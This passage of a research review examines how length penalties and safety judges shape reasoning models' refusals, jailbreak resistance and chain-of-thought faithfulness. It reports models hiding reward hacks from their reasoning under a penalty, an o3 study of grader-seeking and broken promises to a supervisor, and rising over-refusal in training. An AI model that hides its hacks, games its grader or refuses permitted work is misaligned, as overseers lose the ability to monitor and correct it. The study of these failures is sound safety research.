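Researchers can also vary how much a model thinks without changing its weights, which rules out overwritten refusals as a cause. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAFECHAIN*, tested six models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 in this way. They prevented thinking by starting each response with an empty chain of thought, and limited it by inserting one sentence, in the model's voice, saying it could answer without thinking much. They extended thinking by replacing the marker that ends it, often with "Wait", until they had done so ten times or the model had written 10,000 tokens.

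The table shows the percentage of safe responses for four of the models, first on the StrongREJECT requests and then on jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak.

| Model | Normal thinking | None | Little | Extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 19 / 49 | 95 / 93 | 71 / 68 | 31 / 61 |
| 7B | 36 / 50 | 100 / 89 | 94 / 64 | 42 / 52 |
| 14B | 43 / 55 | 100 / 98 | 99 / 81 | 73 / 58 |
| 70B | 55 / 67 | 100 / 99 | 100 / 95 | 87 / 74 |

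All six models were safest with no thinking, less safe with extra thinking, and least safe with the normal amount, so safety does not rise or fall steadily with the length of thinking.

Some of the safety gain from removing the chain of thought comes from how responses were scored. Jiang and colleagues counted a response as safe only if its chain of thought and answer, taken together, were safe, and an empty chain of thought can't contain anything harmful. When they scored the two parts separately for normal responses to StrongREJECT, 22% had an unsafe chain of thought followed by a safe answer. But another 35% were unsafe in both parts, so the scoring can't fully explain why nearly 100% of responses were safe once the chain of thought was removed.

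Jiang and colleagues didn't test their models on harmless requests, so the models without thinking may have refused more requests of every kind. Ri and colleagues' results make this likely, since three of their four models refused harmless requests more often with thinking turned off.

The two studies found different effects from extra thinking. Ri and colleagues report that forcing a model to think past its natural stopping point doesn't change the pattern they found. In Jiang and colleagues' test, the 70B model's share of safe responses on StrongREJECT rose from 55% to 87% with extra thinking. The studies used different models, and Ri and colleagues scored only the final answer, so either difference could explain the conflicting results.

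Jiang and colleagues also noticed that unsafe responses tend to be longer than safe ones. Refusing usually takes fewer words than giving harmful instructions, so this difference doesn't show that length causes harm.

By contrast, the L1 models that Balaji and colleagues fine-tuned for safety became safer as the requested length rose. Both results come from models with fixed weights, but those L1 models had learned to plan for a requested length, and the shortest request was 512 tokens. Jiang and colleagues forced openings on models that had never been trained with them. Their test shows that a model can refuse well with almost no reasoning, but it doesn't show that training with a length penalty would produce this behavior.

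### Teaching safety with short reasoning

Training can make a model safe with short reasoning if the examples are good. Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, trained four models to imitate 1,000 safe responses to harmful prompts and 100 responses to harmless ones. They varied the reasoning in the safe responses:

- long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, either as it came or written under instructions to refuse firmly and not reconsider
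- short reasoning from GPT-4o
- a template, also filled in by GPT-4o, that checks the request against eight categories of harm
- no reasoning, only an empty chain of thought and a stock refusal

The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over 50 plain harmful questions and two kinds of jailbreak.

| Model | Before training | Long, as it came | Long, firm | Short | Template | None |
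|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.3 | 38.0 | 6.7 | 7.3 | 4.0 | 63.3 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 60.0 | 36.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 7.3 | 34.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.0 | 58.0 | 6.7 | 12.7 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 52.0 | 31.3 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 26.7 |

Short reasoning worked about as well as firm long reasoning and much better than DeepSeek-R1's ordinary reasoning. Each percentage is based on 150 attempts, so differences of a few points mean little. Which model writes the examples may matter as much as their length. Attacks on the 7B model succeeded 7.3% of the time when GPT-4o wrote the short examples and 14.7% of the time when Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote them.

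Ordinary long reasoning did poorly partly because of a habit that Zhang and colleagues call weak vacillation. The model rejects the harmful request but wavers over the harmless-looking parts of a jailbreak, such as playing a character. In one comparison on the 7B model, removing training examples that showed this habit cut the attack success rate from 45% to 21%. A safety filter didn't help, because such examples contain nothing harmful. A guard model used as a judge during reinforcement learning could easily pass them too.

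The examples without reasoning are close to what a safety score and a length penalty would together favour on a harmful prompt. Training on them left the 7B model as vulnerable to attacks as before and only partly protected two other models. It protected Qwen3-14B better than training on any other kind of example, but the model's score on the programming test LiveCodeBench fell from 63.9% to 25.9%. The 32B model's MATH-500 score fell from 92.2% to 52.2%. So if the combined reward led a model to refuse without reasoning, the result could be poor safety, damaged reasoning or both. Reinforcement learning may do less damage than supervised training, as it did in the earlier comparisons.

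With short reasoning, the models refused only 3% to 12% of the harmless XSTest questions, largely because of the 100 harmless examples. Without those examples, the 7B model refused up to 54.7%.

### The same training with and without the penalty

One experiment from 2026 comes closer to isolating the length penalty. Two researchers trained Qwen3-4B on about 2,400 maths problems with a length penalty, and trained another copy in the same way without one. They used Arora and Zanette's reward, which in full is

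$$r = c\,\big(1 - \alpha\,\sigma(z)\big), \qquad z = \frac{\ell - \mu}{s}$$

where *c* and ℓ are correctness and length, as before, μ and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of length among the correct responses to the same problem, and σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. With α = 0.4, a correct answer of average length earns 0.8, and even an extremely long one earns about 0.6.

The refusal tests used 2,500 requests involving fraud and deception, and compared three models trained with and without the length penalty. With the penalty, terse refusals increased by roughly 5 percentage points for Qwen3-4B, 8 for a 7B model and 3 for Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-8B, while refusals with an explanation became less common. The total share of requests refused changed only slightly, and the direction varied by model.

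The arithmetic of the combined reward implies that models will shift from explained refusals to unexplained ones. That shift appeared in this experiment even though the training contained only maths problems, so a length penalty applied directly to refusals would probably strengthen it. However, the experiment showed no sign of the large loss of safety that Zeng and colleagues found after L1 training. One possible reason is that both copies of the model received the maths training, so comparing them doesn't measure any damage from that training. The two studies also used different models, harmful requests and length rewards, so their results don't show which part of L1's training made Qwen3-8B less safe.

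The penalty also seems to encourage shortcuts. When asked to count the spelling mistakes in a 2,500-token text that contained one, Qwen3-4B was right 94% of the time before training and 84% after training with the penalty, a drop of about 2.3 standard errors with 100 attempts each. Before training, the model checked the text word by word. In half of its wrong answers after training, it checked paragraph by paragraph and reported no mistakes. Instructing it to work step by step restored the word-by-word check. Because this comparison is with the untrained model, it doesn't separate the effect of the penalty from that of the maths training.

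In a programming task, the model whose reasoning had been shortened the most often made the requested change but stopped before copying out the rest of the code. When the researchers rearranged the code so that a later part also needed changing, the model completed the task. Its chain of thought gave no sign that it planned to leave anything out, so a developer who relied on reading it would have missed this behaviour.

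These mostly mild effects may not carry over to standard GRPO, which divides the advantages by their standard deviation, because the researchers left out that step. *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* reports that adding it made both length and accuracy drop sharply, and attributes this to the cancellation described earlier.

### Different meanings of faithful reasoning

A chain of thought is more useful for oversight if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. The same two researchers tested faithfulness with multiple-choice questions from MMLU. They added a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain option, and looked only at cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. They counted the reasoning as faithful if it used the hint as a reason for the answer. By this measure, models trained with stronger length penalties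 were more faithful.

Shorter responses tend to be more faithful, which accounted for about 41% of the increase in faithfulness. The researchers got this figure by calculating how faithful the original Qwen3-4B would have been if its responses had been as short as those of the most heavily penalised model. They found no convincing explanation for the rest of the increase.

Arora and Zanette had reached the opposite conclusion about their own models, using a different definition of faithfulness. They searched the reasoning for words such as "Stanford" and "professor" and counted any match as faithful. Suppose a model writes that the professor favours B but that it must think for itself, and then picks B. The word search counts this as faithful, but the later test doesn't, because the model denies relying on the hint.

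To check that the definition explained the disagreement, the two researchers applied both measures to Arora and Zanette's models. The word search largely reproduced the original decline, while their own measure showed an increase. They also had to move the hint within the prompt to match the earlier figures, so the results also depend on details such as the hint's position.

The newer definition is the better test of whether the reasoning is honest. The word search is still useful, because readers can learn from even a misleading mention that the hint was there. A length penalty could therefore make the reasoning more honest when it discusses a hint, but leave readers with fewer clues overall.

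Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, define faithfulness by prediction. Another language model sees a question and the tested model's answer, then guesses how the tested model will answer a similar question. It guesses once without the chain of thought and once with it. If its accuracy is *a*₀ without and *a*₁ with, faithfulness is

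$$\frac{a_1 - a_0}{1 - a_0}$$

Raising accuracy from 60% to 72%, for example, gives a score of 30%, because the chain of thought removes 30% of the errors.

One study trained three reasoning models on maths with L1 and two other length rewards. It tested the L1 models at three requested lengths, giving 15 comparisons with the original models in total. Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of them, mainly because the trained models answered the same question less consistently, which makes any model harder to predict. One original model predicted diabetes for every patient with a diabetic glucose level. After L1 training, it still named glucose as the main factor, but it predicted diabetes in only 91% of samples for those patients and in about a quarter of samples for patients with normal glucose. Its faithfulness score on this task fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

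Shorter reasoning wasn't always less faithful. One of the other length rewards cut Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 65% and raised its faithfulness score from 29.8% to 33.1%. But all 15 comparisons are with untrained models, so the inconsistency could come from the maths training rather than the length rewards.

Lewis-Lim et al. also tested monitorability, whether a second model reading only the chain of thought can tell that something in the prompt changed the answer. The trained models mostly remained monitorable. The main exception was L1 with a request for 512 tokens, on medical questions that included a misleading remark about what colleagues believe. Qwen3-4B's monitorability score on these questions fell from 0.87 to 0.62, where 1 is perfect. When Qwen3-8B gave the suggested answer, the monitor judged that its reasoning had ignored the remark in 40% of cases, up from 6% for the original model.

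This result is hard to reconcile with the MMLU test, where the reasoning disclosed hints more often. The medical test used different hints and a different scoring method, and L1 requires a specific length, whereas the reward in the other experiment only favours shorter correct answers. On Qwen3-4B, the loss was small when the same L1 model was asked for 3,000 tokens and grew as the requested length fell. Since the weights were identical, the shorter request must have made the hints' influence harder to detect.

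## What developers report from full-scale training

Most of the training experiments described so far used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer. Developers' technical reports cover larger models and longer runs, and show that length penalties and judge-scored rewards are both in regular use. Reports that clearly describe applying a length penalty and a safety score to the same prompts are hard to find.

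### Who penalises length, and on what

*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), a report on an open model from NVIDIA, describes using a safety classifier to filter training data. The developers first sort each sensitive request by the kind of response it needs, such as pointing to a helpline, refusing with a brief explanation, or answering only the harmless part. They then remove any response that the classifier flags as unsafe. Unsafe responses that the classifier misses stay in the data, but this step doesn't reward the model for producing more of them.

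*What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes five later training setups for a newer model in the series. One penalised long failures by taking up to 0.25 from the reward of any response that passed 32,768 tokens and scored at or below its group's mean. When every response in a group has the same reward, they are all at the mean, so all the long ones would lose reward. But this training subtracts the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation, so a small penalty stays small. Few responses to safety prompts would come near 32,768 tokens anyway.

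Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) takes the opposite approach and penalises only successful responses, and only in groups where the share of successes exceeds a minimum. Within those groups, it penalises only responses longer than a chosen percentile of the successful lengths. In mathematics or programming, the minimum spares hard problems, which need long reasoning. If a safety score replaced success, the penalty would apply to groups that are mostly safe, which is where needless refusals do best. The percentile would reduce their advantage. In the earlier group of three cake recipes and one refusal, a median reference would be 1,350 tokens, so the refusal would tie with the 1,200-token recipe and beat only the two longer ones.

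*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes the closest match to the combined reward, used to train a model for Indian languages. The policy generates 16 responses to each prompt, and a judge compares each response with its two neighbours in a ring. The reward also includes terms for consistent script, repetition and the length of the reasoning. Nothing in the description suggests that the judge scores safety.

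The developers tried three length terms. Rewarding the shortest chain of thought reduced reasoning to zero. A two-sided ramp cut reasoning by 60% and lowered AIME scores by more than 25 points. They kept a one-sided penalty, which preserved the judge's ratings of answer quality.

The judge must pick a winner in every comparison, which is meant to prevent groups with identical scores. If the developers tested all three length terms with this judge, as the report implies, then reasoning can disappear even without such groups. The judge's input also excluded the reasoning, so dropping it didn't lower the judge's score unless the answers became noticeably worse.

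### Beam's two teachers

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes both kinds of reward in more detail. Beam is an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters from the company Reflection, which first trained two teacher models separately. The agentic teacher learned mathematics, programming and other long tasks, while the alignment teacher learned safety, accuracy, instruction following and helpfulness. Reflection then merged the two by training a third model, the student, to match a teacher's word probabilities on responses the student had written itself. On safety prompts, the student always learned from the alignment teacher.

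The agentic teacher's reward included a linear length penalty. When a judge found that a solution had passed its tests by cheating, the solution lost its credit for correctness but still received the length penalty. Short wrong answers therefore received higher rewards than long ones, as they did under the plain linear penalty that preceded a collapse in Lee and colleagues' small model. Beam's response lengths nevertheless stayed fairly stable, and its test scores kept rising. This may be because Reflection removed tasks on which nearly all attempts succeeded or nearly all failed, which would have made groups with uniform outcomes less common. The report doesn't test this explanation.

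The alignment teacher's helpfulness training also had a linear penalty, this time on the length of the final answer, to offset the judge's preference for long answers. This was in addition to a penalty on reasoning effort. Two more judges lowered the reward for answers that were padded or that withheld content, including unwarranted refusals. Reflection weighted each of these two judges' flags by how often the flag matched human labels. A developer could do the same with a safety judge that often flags safe answers, but would need to measure the judge's precision again as the policy changed.

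Reflection mentions no length term in its description of the safety reward and doesn't say whether the penalty for reasoning effort also applied to safety prompts. The agentic teacher's length penalty could affect Beam's safety behaviour only through the merging.

### How safety training changed Beam

The alignment teacher was first trained to imitate examples, 1.6% of which concerned safety. In reinforcement learning, safety tasks then made up a fixed 5% of the data. They included harmful, borderline and harmless requests, with five harmful tasks for every harmless one. Reflection left out tasks that the model already handled reliably.

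The judge's scoring rule is simple:

| Request | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusing, or redirecting the conversation | Answering |
| Harmless | Answering | Refusing, or redirecting the conversation |

The rule has no separate row for borderline requests, so each one presumably counts as harmful or harmless. The judge also receives context that depends on the task: the earlier turns of a conversation, the original harmful request behind a jailbreak, or the unsafe action in an agent's task. This should reduce missed violations on disguised requests, where a guard model that reads only the prompt and response has less information.

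If borderline tasks follow the same five-to-one ratio of harmful to harmless, refusing everything would pass five-sixths of the tasks, and answering everything would pass one-sixth. When the model is unsure, refusing has the higher expected score if the request is more than 50% likely to be harmful. Because harmful tasks are five times as common, even wording that is three times as frequent among harmless tasks as among harmful ones would usually come from a harmful task.

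A length penalty would lower that threshold, as with Yao and colleagues' reward. If the penalty took 0.15 more from an answer than from a refusal, refusing would have the higher expected reward once the chance of harm exceeded 42.5%.

Reflection reports only the relative change in Beam's behaviour at each stage, measured on its own conversational safety test. The approximate rates in the table are calculated backwards from the released model's scores, with the reported relative change in brackets.

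| Stage | Harmful requests refused or redirected | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| After imitation | about 86% | about 83% |
| After reinforcement learning | about 93% (+8.3%) | about 74% (−10.5%) |
| After merging | 88.9% (−4.4%) | 81.5% (+9.9%) |

During reinforcement learning, the share of harmless requests that the model didn't answer rose from about 17% to 26%, even though the judge gave every such response a failing grade. Penalizing needless refusals therefore doesn't guarantee fewer of them, at least when harmful tasks make up most of the training mix. Kim and colleagues found the same tendency in a much smaller model when they raised the share of harmful prompts.

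Merging reversed most of the increase in over-refusal and a little over half of the gain on harmful requests. Reflection saw this pattern consistently across its training iterations but doesn't explain it. The student may have copied the alignment teacher imperfectly.

In an earlier comparison, Reflection also enlarged the alignment teacher from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters, with the same data and recipe. Over-refusal fell by 48.7% in relative terms, while the pass rate on harmful requests fell by 3.1%. Over-refusal rates measured on small models may therefore overstate those of large models.

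### Predicting which behaviours will spread

Reflection also developed a formula for predicting which behaviours reinforcement learning will amplify. Suppose a behaviour appears in a fraction π of responses and earns *g* within-group standard deviations more than the alternatives. Its log-odds then change at a rate of about

$$2\,\kappa\eta\, g\,\pi(1-\pi)$$

where κη is a constant that Reflection fitted on one completed run. A related equation for the reward itself predicted gains across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79.

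Reflection applied the formula to habits such as unnecessary formatting, but it also fits short refusals. In the cake group under the summed reward, the refusal's advantage is about 2.2 standard deviations above the recipes' average. If *g* stays at that value, the log-odds of refusing grow about 190 times faster when one response in four is a refusal than when one in a thousand is. A developer could measure π and *g* from a few dozen scored groups before training.

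### When a penalty reaches the reasoning

Scoring a model's reasoning can change what it writes without improving its behavior. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the run's figures in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and not part of any production model.

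During training, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that indicate reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If those features track the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled, while openly discussed ones fell by only about 10%. A developer who counted suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while the problem grew. In a comparable run after Google removed the grader's access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty on the reasoning caused the model to leave hacks unmentioned, though it rests on two runs.

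A safety judge that scores the chain of thought, as Qwen3Guard did in the Qwen team's training, could have a similar effect. The model might stop writing objectionable reasoning without changing the behaviour that the reasoning would have revealed. This would still help with some requests, because bomb-making instructions in a visible chain of thought are harmful in themselves. Losing that reasoning is worse with agents, because the harm comes from their actions and the reasoning may be the only warning.

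Agarwal and colleagues let their judge read the agent's reasoning and tool calls so that it could penalise unsafe steps even when the final answer was acceptable, but this could also train the agent to hide its intentions. Reflection was more cautious with its agentic teacher. It showed only the final code to the judge that looked for cheating in programming tasks, and it monitored the reasoning separately without rewarding or penalising it.

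The Google incident isn't evidence about length penalties, because the model could avoid the penalty in that case by leaving out particular statements, however long the rest of its reasoning was. A length penalty rewards the removal of any token equally, whether it belongs to an admission of cheating or a repeated calculation. Training with one might remove admissions too, but the tests of faithfulness under length penalties gave mixed results.

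### Models that side with their grader

Reinforcement learning might also teach a model to work out what its grader rewards and do that, regardless of what its users or developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. Apollo Research and OpenAI measured it in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one training run that included no safety training.

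The difficulty is that a model that follows its developers' wishes and one that follows its grader behave identically when the two agree. The researchers therefore trained two copies of each version on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and another party preferred the opposite style. The other copy's documents swapped the preferences. If *R* is how often a copy uses the first style, the gap is

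$$R(\text{grader prefers it}) - R(\text{grader prefers the opposite})$$

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The other party was the user, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, a fictional EU law.

The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports results for four versions of o3 on 14 programming tests. On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, while gaps between the other parties changed little. The growth was clear on two of the four main tests and smaller or mixed on the other two. The researchers examined several other explanations, including that later versions had absorbed the documents better, and found none that accounted for the change.

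In a second experiment, honesty conflicted with finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed for the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version already broke the promise close to 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so most of its change came from becoming more honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A model like this could behave well in a safety test because it expected a safety judge to score it.

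A held-out judge may not catch a model that behaves safely whenever it expects any judge.

The study doesn't show that safety judges produce reward-seeking. Its documents about code style described an automatic code grader, and the experiment had no safety judge and didn't vary a length penalty. All the o3 versions also come from a single run, so the trend might differ in another run. The method did pass a reasonable check, in which a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack showed an average gap of 86 points in the grader's favour, compared with 33 for the original model.

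### Missing comparisons

Developers change many things between training stages, which makes their results hard to attribute. When Beam's alignment teacher began to refuse more harmless requests, 95% of its reinforcement learning data was not about safety. About 3% trained it to admit when it didn't know a fact, giving it half the full reward for declining to answer. Reflection worried that the model could start declining in other tasks too. The rise in over-refusal could therefore come partly from that training, and separating its effect from that of the safety training would require a run without the safety tasks or without the factual ones.

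Reflection analysed 318 post-training runs, so it clearly had the means to compare safety with and without a length term, but its report includes no such comparison. It gives stage-by-stage safety results only for the released model. Google disclosed its incident because someone analysed an existing small run, and similar accidents elsewhere may have gone unnoticed or unpublished. The report on the Indian-language model covers its two failed length terms in one sentence, without their weights or any safety results.

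Developers also choose which failures to describe, so the number of published incidents is a poor guide to how often failures happen. If a report doesn't mention a length penalty in safety training, the developer may not have used one, or may have used one without reporting it.
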